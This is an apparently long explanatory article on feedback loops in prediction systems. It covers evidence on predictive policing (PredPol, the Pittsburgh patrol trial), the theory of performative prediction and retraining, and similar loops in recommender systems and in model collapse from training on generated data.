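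The comparison also doesn't measure how much patrols add to the records, because officers patrolled the boxes on both maps. The algorithm produced a map even on the analyst's days, so the researchers could have measured this by comparing the records for its boxes between days when officers received its map and days when they didn't. Brantingham and colleagues don't report that comparison, but an economist later made a similar one in another city.

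### A change of inputs in November 2019

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol marked 24 boxes on the map in each district for every day shift. Until November 20, 2019, its forecasts used robberies, aggravated assaults, vehicle thefts, burglaries from cars and calls about gunshots. The department then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed which boxes were marked. PredPol kept computing the old list but no longer delivered it. Jabri could therefore compare boxes on the old list before the change, when officers received that list, with boxes on it afterward, when they didn't. She adjusted for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crime and whether it was also on the new list.

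Delivering a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30 percent of the average. Crime also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, so offenders don't seem to have simply moved to a neighboring box. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, an increase as large as the average. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby, or that officers hear the shots and call them in. Reported traffic incidents may also have risen, by 0.8 per 1,000 boxes, but this estimate is only marginally significant.

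Jabri estimates that the patrols widened racial disparities in some arrests. They reduced arrests of White people for serious violent crimes but hardly changed arrests of Black people for the same crimes. There is weaker evidence that the patrols increased arrests of Black people in traffic incidents.

Jabri's estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in serious crime runs from almost zero to nearly 6 incidents per 1,000 boxes. A second method, which compares boxes just above and just below the cutoff for the map, also gives a fall, of 5 per 1,000, but Jabri had to reconstruct PredPol's risk scores with a neural network to use it. In the main comparison, the delivered boxes all date from before the change and the undelivered ones from after it, so the result depends on how well her controls account for the change of season. The department kept no record of where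 its patrol cars went, so Jabri takes the rise in gunshot calls as a sign that officers did visit the boxes.

If she is right, the same patrols both lower and raise the forecast. They prevent some of the predicted robberies and car thefts, which makes those predictions self-negating, but they also lead to more gunshot calls, which makes predictions of those calls self-fulfilling. Both kinds of record went into the same forecast. If every record counted equally, the three missing crimes would outweigh the extra half a call, and a box's score would tend to fall after patrols.

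Other departments chose inputs that could make a feedback loop more likely. The forecasts that Jabri studied did not use traffic incidents, but in Piscataway, where police also predicted drug crimes, The Markup found that many of the predictions were for drunk driving and other traffic offences, most of which officers discover themselves.

The effect on any one box was probably small. By Jabri's estimate, putting a box on the map for every day shift of a year would prevent about one serious crime there. But of the boxes on the old list at least once in the nine months she studied, 83 percent were there for 30 or fewer day shifts, which would prevent less than a tenth of a crime per box. A change that small would be undetectable amid the ordinary variation in crime.

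### Deterrence without PredPol

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, tested deterrence more directly, using their own forecasts in a trial with the Pittsburgh police. They divided each of the city's six police zones in half and chose hot spots in both halves every week. They told officers about the hot spots in only one half, and the next week the halves swapped roles. Over 12 months, the hot spots officers were told about got about 13 patrols a week, while the others got about two.

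The patrolled hot spots had 71 homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults, 25 percent fewer than the 95 in the others. On those two totals alone, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Fitzpatrick and colleagues get much stronger evidence (p < 0.001) from a regression on the number of patrols each hot spot received. They did not randomize that number, but they found no sign that officers favored or avoided the hot spots with more crime.

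Only foot patrols made a measurable difference. This is a problem for PredPol, because officials in some cities told The Markup that officers often drove to a prediction box and did their paperwork there. Jabri's 30 percent figure also looks high, unless officers in the jurisdiction she studied did more than park in the boxes.

The Pittsburgh trial also provides rare evidence of how much patrols discover. Officers made four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each one. Two were for minor drug offences that the officers saw themselves, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Officers may have recorded other incidents without making an arrest, but four arrests is still far below the one discovery in ten visits that an urn model might assume. The department had told officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. In Los Angeles,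 by contrast, officers told a senior commander that they were "hyper-alert" inside PredPol's boxes, according to Isaac. How much a patrol discovers seems to depend heavily on what officers do when they arrive.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues took several precautions against a feedback loop. They predicted only serious violent crimes, most of which enter the records as reported incidents. Because the halves alternated, no block received the extra patrols two weeks in a row. Half of the hot spots came from a model designed to detect temporary departures from a block's usual crime level, and over the year these hot spots covered five times as much of the city as the permanent ones. The models received new crime data every week, so patrols could have influenced later forecasts, but the researchers didn't measure whether they did.

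### How deterrence reverses the loop

Suppose a map has room for one block. Without patrols, block E would have 10 burglaries a year and block F would have 8, and daily patrols reduce burglary by 30 percent. The software starts with E, whose recorded burglaries fall towards 7 a year. Once these drop below 8, F replaces E on the map. Eventually the two blocks alternate, with E on the map on about 81 percent of days and F on the rest. Each then records about 7.6 burglaries a year.

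An early mistake doesn't last in this loop. If the software had started with F, patrols would have pushed F's count down to 5.6, and E would have replaced it. The loop also spreads patrols out, whereas the drug-crime loop concentrates them. But deterrence can only put a block on the map if its crime rate is close to the highest block's. If F's count without patrols were only 6 burglaries, E would stay on the map permanently.

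Even when the patrols end up reasonably well divided, the records make the two blocks look equally risky, although E would have 25 percent more burglaries than F if the patrols stopped. If a department withdrew its patrols from E because the numbers there were falling, burglaries would rise again. PredPol's formula has no term for patrols, so it can't predict this increase.

Deterrence may also have been weaker than the company's trial implied. With an average amount of patrol, crime in the three Los Angeles divisions was 7.4 percent lower with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent lower with the analyst's. Brantingham and colleagues accept that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Isaac cites a report that crime fell by as much as 16 percent over the same period in divisions that didn't use the software.

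### 5.9 million predictions

The largest body of evidence on PredPol in use is a leaked set of 5.9 million predictions for 38 police agencies, which Gizmodo and The Markup analyzed in 2021. The most-targeted neighborhoods had disproportionately many Black or Latino residents in at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, and disproportionately many low-income households in at least 27.

However, a neighborhood's racial makeup correlated only weakly with the number of predictions it received. The median correlation was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for White residents. Ten jurisdictions didn't fit the general pattern of race and income. In Farmers Branch, Texas, for example, many predictions fell on the parking lots of shops and sports fields in wealthier, mostly White areas.

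The software repeatedly predicted crime in the same places. A few neighborhoods received more than 11,000 predictions each, while others went years without one. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software made 19 predictions a day for an area with 1,810 residents. The company said this was partly because the police had set up too many shifts. At one public housing complex in the city, the software predicted an assault about five times a day over 20 months. Police made 31 arrests there in that period, only four of them for assault or domestic violence.

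Repeated predictions for the same place don't prove a feedback loop on their own. The Markup's account of Buena Vista, a housing complex in Elgin, shows how hard the cause can be to identify. The software made 2,900 predictions for the complex in 29 months, compared with 154 for a mostly White area four miles away. Police made 121 arrests at Buena Vista in nearly three years, and the department's deputy chief confirmed that those incidents, along with emergency calls, went into the algorithm. But he said officers were there because of two police programs focused on the complex, not because of the predictions. If he was right, there was no feedback loop at Buena Vista, because the predictions didn't affect the patrols even though the patrols affected the predictions.

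One way to look for a loop is to check whether predictions became more concentrated over time. The Markup added up each neighborhood's predictions over the whole period, so its totals can't show a trend. Even if there was a loop, the leaked predictions might not contain a trend, because they begin in 2018 and Los Angeles had used the algorithm since 2011. In simulations with a one-year memory, the error stops growing after about a year, so a loop that started years earlier could have looked steady by 2018.

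A better test would need data on where officers went and who reported each crime. Of the 38 agencies, only Plainfield gave The Markup more than a few days of data on officers' visits, and its officers weren't following the map. Plainfield's crime reports also didn't show whether a member of the public or an officer on patrol had reported the incident.

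## Performative prediction, the general theory

Economists and sociologists worried about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before predictive policing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the modern research, begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would react to any forecast they took seriously. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a false rumour of insolvency that causes a run on a healthy bank. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, proved that a published forecast can still come true when people react to it. If a candidate gets 40 percent of the vote plus a quarter of whatever share a pollster forecasts, a forecast of 50 percent leads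 to a result of 52.5 percent, but a forecast of 53.3 percent comes true. Such a forecast exists whenever the result changes continuously with the forecast, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal, where forecast and result are equal.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) points out that these proofs don't tell the pollster how to find the forecast. They also concern a single number, while a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for every borrower, patient or city block.

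### Stable and optimal models

Standard machine-learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, whatever model the developer chooses. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption in a paper that first appeared in 2020 and founded the field. They replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss, or error, on a data point $z$, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

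$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The parameters appear twice, because changing the model alters both the predictions and the data used to score them. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model, $\theta_{PS}$, satisfies a different condition:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

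A stable model fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model does, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The coin has a label $X$, either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts a chance of heads of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true chance is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the coin's bias without feedback and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback. With squared error as the loss, the model that would be best without feedback has $\theta = \mu$, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal model has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table shows the result of deploying each model when $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

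| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast for a coin labelled +1 | True chance of heads after deployment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without feedback | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.0% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads but has a lower error, because the error also depends on how random the coin is. A fair coin is the hardest to predict, and a more extreme forecast makes the coin less fair. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the error by changing the data steering, in contrast to learning, which fits the model to the data as they are. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the error on the current data by 0.0017, but the resulting change in the data lowers it by 0.0028.

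A developer can test whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and checking whether it changes. Testing whether it is optimal is much harder. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model itself would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give the developer no reason to switch, even if another model would be better.

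### When retraining settles

In the coin example, a developer who starts with $\theta = 0.1$ and keeps retraining gets 0.12, then 0.124, then 0.1248. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to the stable value of 0.125. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if three quantities satisfy a condition.

The first is the sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

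$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

A change of size 1 in the deployed model moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a change in slope moves its lowest point, so the next model moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is below 1, the changes shrink with every round. In the coin example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$.

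Retraining can fail when a small change in the forecast can abruptly change the data. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower, so retraining produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A block where patrols prevent all crime would behave like this. A high forecast brings a patrol, which prevents crime that week. The software then rates the block as safe, the patrol leaves, and crime returns. Each of these forecasts is as wrong as it can be, and no stable forecast exists. The optimal forecast is 1/2 every time.

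Patrol maps also change abruptly at their cutoff, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, even if each patrol has only a small effect.

Retraining can also fail when the loss has no curvature, no matter how weak the feedback is. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line, so the best parameter is always at one end of the allowed range, −1 or 1. Each deployment tilts the line slightly the other way, so retraining moves the parameter to the opposite end.

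Some systems can tolerate much stronger feedback than the theorem's condition allows. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 loan applicants, who adjust three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. Of the feedback strengths they tried, only the weakest, 0.01, met the condition. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that retraining still came close to settling at a strength of 10, but not at 100.

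Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that a forecaster can handle jumps by randomizing. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, the forecaster could publish a number just below 1/2 half the time and just above it the other half. The average outcome would then be 1/2, which matches the average forecast. The paper gives a general method for finding such forecasts from data, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ observations. The method requires that predictions change only the outcomes, not the model's input features. PredPol's inputs are past incidents, which earlier predictions may have influenced.

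The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, no matter which models came before. But residents who lost trust in the police under one forecast may keep avoiding them under the next. Other researchers have extended the theory to cases where the data also depends on earlier deployments.

### Changing crime and changing the records

Perdomo and colleagues list predictive policing among their examples and cite both the Oakland simulation and the urn paper. But they describe a different loop, in which patrols deter crime where forecasts are high instead of discovering more of it.

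Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review a classification of feedback loops that separates the two effects. In an outcome feedback loop, a decision changes the outcome itself, such as when a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default. In a model feedback loop, a decision determines which cases enter the data, such as when a bank can observe repayment only for applicants it approved. In policing, deterrence is an outcome loop, while an officer recording a drug sale that would have happened anyway is a model loop.

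The distribution map covers whatever data the developer receives, so it can describe both patrols that change how much crime happens and patrols that change only which crimes the police see. But performative risk means something different in each case. If patrols deter burglary and victims report every burglary that still happens, a model with low performative risk is good at predicting burglary. If patrols affect only which drug sales the police see, low performative risk shows only that the model is good at predicting police records. If the developer could count every one of those sales, the distribution map would be constant and there would be no performativity.

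The urn model shows how much recorded crime can diverge from actual crime. With the earlier discovery rates of 11 percent in area A and 10 percent in area B, if the department refits its model each round using only the discoveries from the latest deployment, each refit multiplies the ratio of A's share of patrols to B's by 1.1. A 50-50 split then passes 90-10 after 24 rounds. The urn takes billions of patrols to reach that split because it never discards old data. The 24 rounds would still be slow, since the department would need thousands of patrols in each round to measure such a small difference in discovery rates.

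In the theory's terms, this runaway loop converges. Once A gets every patrol, every discovery is in A, so refitting no longer changes the model, and it is stable. It is also optimal if its task is to forecast which area the next discovery will come from, because it always forecasts A and is always right, which makes its performative risk zero. The correct split has an average squared error of 0.248, close to the 0.25 of a coin toss. A developer who looked only at performative risk would conclude that the runaway model was perfect.

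### Retraining and stable signals

The 2020 convergence theorem requires weak feedback, but a recommendation system or patrol forecast may strongly influence its own data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what retraining finds in such cases. The analysis assumes that the average outcome for a case $x$ has two parts:

$$\text{average outcome} = s(x) + b\,f(x)$$

One part of the outcome, the stable signal $s(x)$, doesn't depend on the deployed model. The other part is the model's prediction, $f(x)$, multiplied by the feedback strength, $b$. Hardt's example is the time people spend watching a video, which depends partly on the video's quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it in response to the prediction.

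The developer retrains by minimizing squared error plus a penalty, $\delta f(x)^2$, that discourages large predictions. Such a penalty is a form of regularization, but here it weakens the feedback instead of preventing overfitting. Each round of retraining gives

$$f_{t+1}(x) = \frac{s(x) + b\,f_t(x)}{1+\delta}$$

If $b$ lies between $-(1+\delta)$ and $1+\delta$, the predictions converge to

$$\frac{s(x)}{1+\delta-b}$$

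The developer can make retraining converge, however strong the feedback is, by choosing a large enough $\delta$. Suppose that two areas have signals of 10 and 20 incidents and that $b$ is 3. Without a penalty, the forecasts for the first area are 10, 40, 130 and so on. With $\delta$ = 6, the forecasts for the two areas settle at 2.5 and 5. These are far too low, since the areas now record 17.5 and 35 incidents, but they keep the relative sizes of the signals, which is enough to rank the areas.

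If only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this also leads to the stable signal for positive feedback of any strength, as long as the strength is the same for every case. Hardt treats the model and the signal as two directions and shows that the angle between them shrinks. If clicks depend 90 percent on a platform's ranking and 10 percent on quality, a model that starts out unrelated to quality, at a right angle to it, is within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds.

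The result is weaker when feedback differs between cases, as it probably does in policing, where some drug dealing is more visible than the rest. Suppose that two areas have the same signal of 10, but feedback is 0.2 in the first and 0.6 in the second. If the forecasts start from zero and there is no penalty, those for the first area go from 10 to 12 to 12.4 and settle at 10/0.8 = 12.5. Those for the second go from 10 to 16 to 19.6 and settle at 10/0.4 = 25. Both final forecasts match the records, but the second is twice the first even though the signals are equal.

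Unequal feedback can even reverse a ranking. If the first area had a signal of 15, its forecast would settle at 18.75, still below the second area's 25. Hardt acknowledges that the stable model needn't preserve the signal's direction in such cases. The conclusion that retraining preserves rankings therefore depends on feedback being about equally strong everywhere.

A penalty reduces the distortion. With $\delta$ = 1, the two areas with equal signals would settle at 5.6 and 7.1, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2. But the penalty works only if smaller forecasts lead to fewer patrols. A department that always prints a map with 20 boxes sends out the same number of patrols even if the software halves every score.

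Hardt also shows how to separate the signal from the feedback. In the second area, the forecast rose by 6 and then by 3.6. The second increase is 0.6 times the first, so the feedback is 0.6. The signal is the second forecast minus 0.6 times the first, or 16 − 6 = 10. Three successive forecasts are enough to show that the areas have equal signals. But real counts vary randomly, and a count that averages 10 often differs from 10 by three or more, so a police department would need much more data. The method could also give the wrong answer if crime changed for other reasons between forecasts.

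Deterrence corresponds to a negative $b$. In an example with $b$ = −0.3, the signal stays at 10, the number of crimes that would happen without patrols. The forecasts are 10, 7, 7.9 and 7.6 and settle at about 7.7, the number that will happen if the patrols continue.

### Resident reports as the stable signal

Hardt doesn't analyse patrols, but the urn with reported incidents almost fits the same equation. The urn's prediction is $x$, A's share of patrols. On an average day, area A adds

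$$w_r\,r_A + w_d\,d_A\,x$$

incidents to the records. Residents report the first part whether or not an officer is there, so it is the stable signal. The second part is feedback of strength $w_d\,d_A$. For area B, the signal is $w_r\,r_B$ and the feedback is $w_d\,d_B\,(1-x)$. The department then converts the totals into shares, which resembles Hardt's rescaling. If it refits the model on the latest records alone, A's share settles at the same value as in the urn, which keeps old records and so gets there more slowly.

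If a patrol finds equally many incidents in both areas, the share settles at exactly $r_A/(r_A+r_B)$, A's share of the reports, even if the reports have very little weight. A patrol would find equally many if, for instance, every officer could always find an arrest to make but had time to process only one per shift. In the Oakland example, discovery rates rise with crime, so the feedback is stronger in the area with more crime, which is why the share settles at 59.9 percent instead of the correct 56.7.

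Without reports, both signals are zero. Hardt's theorem assumes a signal above zero, so it doesn't apply, and nothing keeps the share near the correct value. The true crime rates affect discoveries only after being multiplied by the number of patrols, so no part of the data depends on crime alone.

Ensign and colleagues filter the records of discovered incidents so that the ratio of kept records between areas doesn't depend on the current split of patrols. Retraining once on enough filtered data therefore gives the correct answer, unless one area already has every patrol.

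A stable signal can still misrepresent where crime occurs. In Bogotá, reporting rates ranged from 13 to 33 percent across districts. If the districts at the two extremes had equal crime, retraining on reports alone would converge to a 28-72 split between them. This split would not count as an error under Hardt's theory, because the reports don't depend on the forecast.

### Changing a population and learning from it

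Most of these results assume unlimited data about everyone the model affects. In practice, a developer might train a model on data from one police district and then use it across the city. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model trained on a sample performs on the whole population when one or both react to its predictions. The paper proves upper limits on the increase in error. These limits rise with the share of the sample that reacts, so there is a trade-off between changing people's behaviour and learning from the data they produce.

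In the worst case, predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-defeating in the population. A police trial could come close to this if officers in the trial district searched hard for drug sales wherever the software sent them, while dealers elsewhere moved indoors when patrols arrived. Arrests in the trial would seem to confirm the forecasts, but the same software would do much worse across the city.

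Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with German employment records. A job centre might offer training to the people whom a model considers most likely to stay unemployed, and successful training would make those predictions wrong. Their sample has 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, the recorded characteristics of 1,816 people, or 3 percent, had changed. From these figures, they calculate with 95 percent confidence that the model's error on the original population exceeds its training error by at most 0.30. The changes in characteristics account for 0.29 of this limit, and the size of the sample accounts for 0.01.

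A limit of 0.30 is loose, because the error measure, logistic loss, is only 0.69 for a model that gives everyone a 50 percent chance. The actual increase could be much smaller. The records don't contain the predictions of any real model, so the 1,816 people may have changed for reasons unrelated to any prediction. The calculation shows how quickly a guarantee weakens when people react, but it doesn't estimate how much a real job centre's model would get worse.

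Repeated retraining can weaken the guarantee further, and if the reactions are strong enough, the limit it sets grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the original model, trained before anyone reacted, and using the later samples only to estimate how many people react.

This seems to contradict Hardt, who treats retraining as the way to find the signal, but the two make different assumptions. Hardt assumes that the feedback adds to the signal in a simple way and that data are unlimited. Rodemann and colleagues assume little more than that small changes in the model cause small changes in the data. Retraining might help a department that has measured how its patrols affect its records, but a department that hasn't would have no assurance that it will help.

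### What a stable model is worth

Perdomo and colleagues call a stable model desirable "from the perspective of the decision maker", who no longer has to retrain it. They don't claim that it is good for anyone else, and it may not be accurate. In a 2025 paper, Perdomo proves that a model can be stable and perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it predicts, and still have the highest possible performative risk. For example, if a coin's chance of heads always equals the forecast, a forecast of 50 percent is stable and calibrated, but no forecast has a larger average error. A forecast of 100 percent is also stable and has no error.

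The urn without reports works like this coin when the two areas have equal discovery rates, because A's share of discoveries always equals its share of patrols. The correct, even split has the highest error, and sending every patrol to one area has the lowest. Performative optimality is therefore no better than stability as a guide to fair or useful patrols.

Peet-Pare and colleagues found that retraining can also settle on a model that works badly for a minority. They generated artificial data in which 80 percent of people belonged to one group and 20 percent to another, and no simple linear model could fit both. Ordinary retraining converged to a model that was about 89 percent accurate for the majority but only 54 percent for the minority. When feedback was weakest, a method that gives more weight to the cases with the largest errors reached 69 percent for the majority and 67 percent for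 the minority, but its overall accuracy was 68 percent instead of 83. Feedback probably didn't cause the gap, since the minority's accuracy under ordinary retraining was 54 percent at all three reported feedback strengths. Ordinary training favours the larger group even without feedback, and retraining didn't correct this.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object more generally to treating performativity as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium. They have worked on prediction systems for governments and argue that any model that informs decisions will change what it predicts, often on purpose. For example, a system that warns supervisors about police officers at risk of misconduct should help prevent the misconduct it predicts. They propose judging a model by comparing its effects with those of the institution's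 previous practice, and recommend "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking".

Their criterion suits policing better than stability does, because a department buys patrol software to reduce crime rather than to stop retraining it. But it is harder to apply, because a department can check for stability with its own records, while measuring effects requires a comparison such as the Pittsburgh trial, which alternated patrols between halves of each police zone. The theory of performative prediction allows for the goal of reducing crime. Perdomo notes that the loss can reward good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts, so a department could look for the model that leads to the fewest crimes.

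The choice of data would still matter. If the department counted only the incidents its officers discovered, the model with the lowest loss would send them to places where they found nothing. To avoid this, the department would have to count victims' reports or survey residents.

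## AI models trained on data that earlier models shaped

Recommendation systems and language models also change their own training data, on a much larger scale than patrol forecasts do. People mostly click on what a recommender shows them, and some of what a language model writes ends up on the web, where developers collect text to train the next one. Less obviously, language models also affect their training data through what people write about AI. The table lists the counterparts of the patrol, the arrest record and the resident's report in these systems.

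| Route | Patrol | Arrest record | Resident's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders | Showing someone an item | A click, purchase or visit | Something the person found without a recommendation |
| Generated text and images | Publishing a model's output | Generated material in the next training set | New material made by people |
| Writing about AI | Predictions of how AI will behave | Published accounts of how it did behave | No clear equivalent |

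### Recommenders

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a paper from DeepMind, gave an early mathematical account of the recommender loop. In its simulation, a recommender shows one user five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. Each item has an interest score, which determines how likely the user is to click. A click moves the score by a small fixed amount, up for some items and down for others, as when people tire of a song. Ignoring the item moves the score equally far the other way. Every method of picking items except random choice soon narrowed to about five items, the ones where clicks raised interest the most.

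Unlike the drug-arrest loop, which changes only the records, this loop changes the user's tastes, so the clicks accurately record an interest that the recommender helped to create. Exploration can make the loop worse. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to a recommender that had exact information about the user's interests, those interests narrowed faster, because the recommender found items that reinforced interest sooner. Larger amounts of noise slowed the narrowing again. The best remedies they found were continuous random exploration and a pool of items that grows at a steady rate. A growing pool is possible on a video platform, which gets new videos every minute, but not in predictive policing, because a city has a fixed number of blocks.

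Restaurant recommenders are a closer parallel to predictive policing, because they send people to physical places. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) used phone location records to simulate 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four American metropolitan areas over three years. Residents kept their real schedules, but on every food trip a recommender suggested up to 20 places within reach, and they went to one. The recommender retrained each week on the previous four months of visits. In a control version, it trained only once.

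By the end, 21 to 71 percent of the venues had no visits from simulated residents, depending on the area and the algorithm, compared with 5 to 30 percent in the control. Retraining accounted for 55 to 75 percent of the loss. A restaurant that went four months without a visit dropped out of the training data, and the recommender stopped suggesting it. The same would happen to a city block if the policing software learned only from discovered incidents and the block had none in the training window. Losses were highest in neighbourhoods that started with few restaurant visits.

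The figures probably overstate a real recommender's effect, because the main simulation assumes that residents always follow the suggestions. Nobody in it tries a restaurant because a friend mentioned it, so after the simulation starts, the data contain no equivalent of a crime that a resident reports to police. The "lost" restaurants also kept their other customers, whose visits were not in the recommender's data.

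Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy that raises the scores of less-visited venues. In Boston it reduced the number of lost venues by 54 to 75 percent and lowered accuracy by less than 15 percent. The accuracy test uses visits made before the simulated recommender existed, so a platform that relied on it would see only the drop in accuracy and not the reduction in lost venues. Measuring the variety in each person's choices could also mislead a platform. In a simulation of online shopping, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that the feedback loop broadened what each customer bought while concentrating total demand on fewer products.

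Evidence from a real platform is rarer. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a randomized experiment on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in 2022, the app gave a higher ranking to clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It boosted the clips for a random tenth of users, only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until a user had received one. The treated group's night-time use rose by about 15 percent that week and was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later. In the weeks after the campaign, the share of videos about games in their feeds was about 4 percent higher than in the control group's, and the share about books was about 2 percent lower.

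Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content. Those users rarely saw it and so rarely watched it, and the system kept showing them little. If so, the boost worked like an exploratory patrol that finds crime on a neglected block. Because the boost was randomized, the experiment shows that it caused the changes, but not that it did so through what the recommender learned. Some users may have acquired a taste for celebrity videos or a habit of staying up, and people who stay up later may get a different mix of videos anyway. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity content in users' feeds before the experiment, which supports the recommender explanation. But users also watched a larger share of the videos in their feeds in almost every category, which could mean either that the recommendations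 improved or that users wanted to use the app more.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned of model collapse, in which generative models lose variety and accuracy when they train repeatedly on generated data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

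An invented example shows how rare phrases disappear. A model learns how common each phrase is from 1,000 sentences, then writes 1,000 sentences for the next model to learn from, and so on. A phrase that occurs in one of the 1,000 sentences will appear once in the next set on average, but there is a 37 percent chance that it won't appear at all. If it is missing, no later model can learn it. After ten generations, the chance that the phrase has disappeared is 84 percent. A phrase that starts in 100 of the 1,000 sentences is almost certain to survive that long.

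No step in this process favours common phrases, since each phrase's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. Chance alone causes the damage, as it does in the urn model when crime is equal and old balls are removed. Hardt shows that a model trained perfectly on an unlimited amount of its own output would not change, so this drift occurs only because data is limited. Real models also fit their data imperfectly, which adds other kinds of error.

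### Keeping the real data

In the example, each generation's data replace the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that this replacement causes the collapse, and finds that collapse does not occur when generated data accumulate alongside the real data.

A simple calculation shows why accumulation helps. Suppose that each model estimates a single number, such as the average length of a sentence, and then generates a new batch of data with that average. The first model learns from a batch of real data and has some typical error. If every later model learns only from the batch before it, each adds a fresh error of the same size, and after 100 models the typical error is ten times the first. If each model instead learns from all the batches so far, the hundredth batch makes up only 1 percent of the data, so its error counts for only a hundredth as much. Independent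 errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total, as a multiple of the first model's error, never exceeds

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \cdots} = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 1.28$$

The urn without removal settles for the same reason.

Accumulation stops the decline, but it doesn't make generated data as good as real data. A hundred batches of real data would have cut the first model's error to a tenth, whereas accumulating generated data raised it slightly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar result for generative models, in which accumulating too much synthetic data produced a worse final model than training only on real data. It also describes adding only the newest model's output to the real data, which avoids collapse if the generated share is small.

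Hardt considers training with some new real data in every round, again assuming unlimited samples. If each training set consists of 10 percent new human text and 90 percent output from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10 percent a round and halves in about seven rounds. The gap still shrinks toward zero if the human share declines slowly, as with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but if the share falls too quickly, as with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never shrinks below half its original size.

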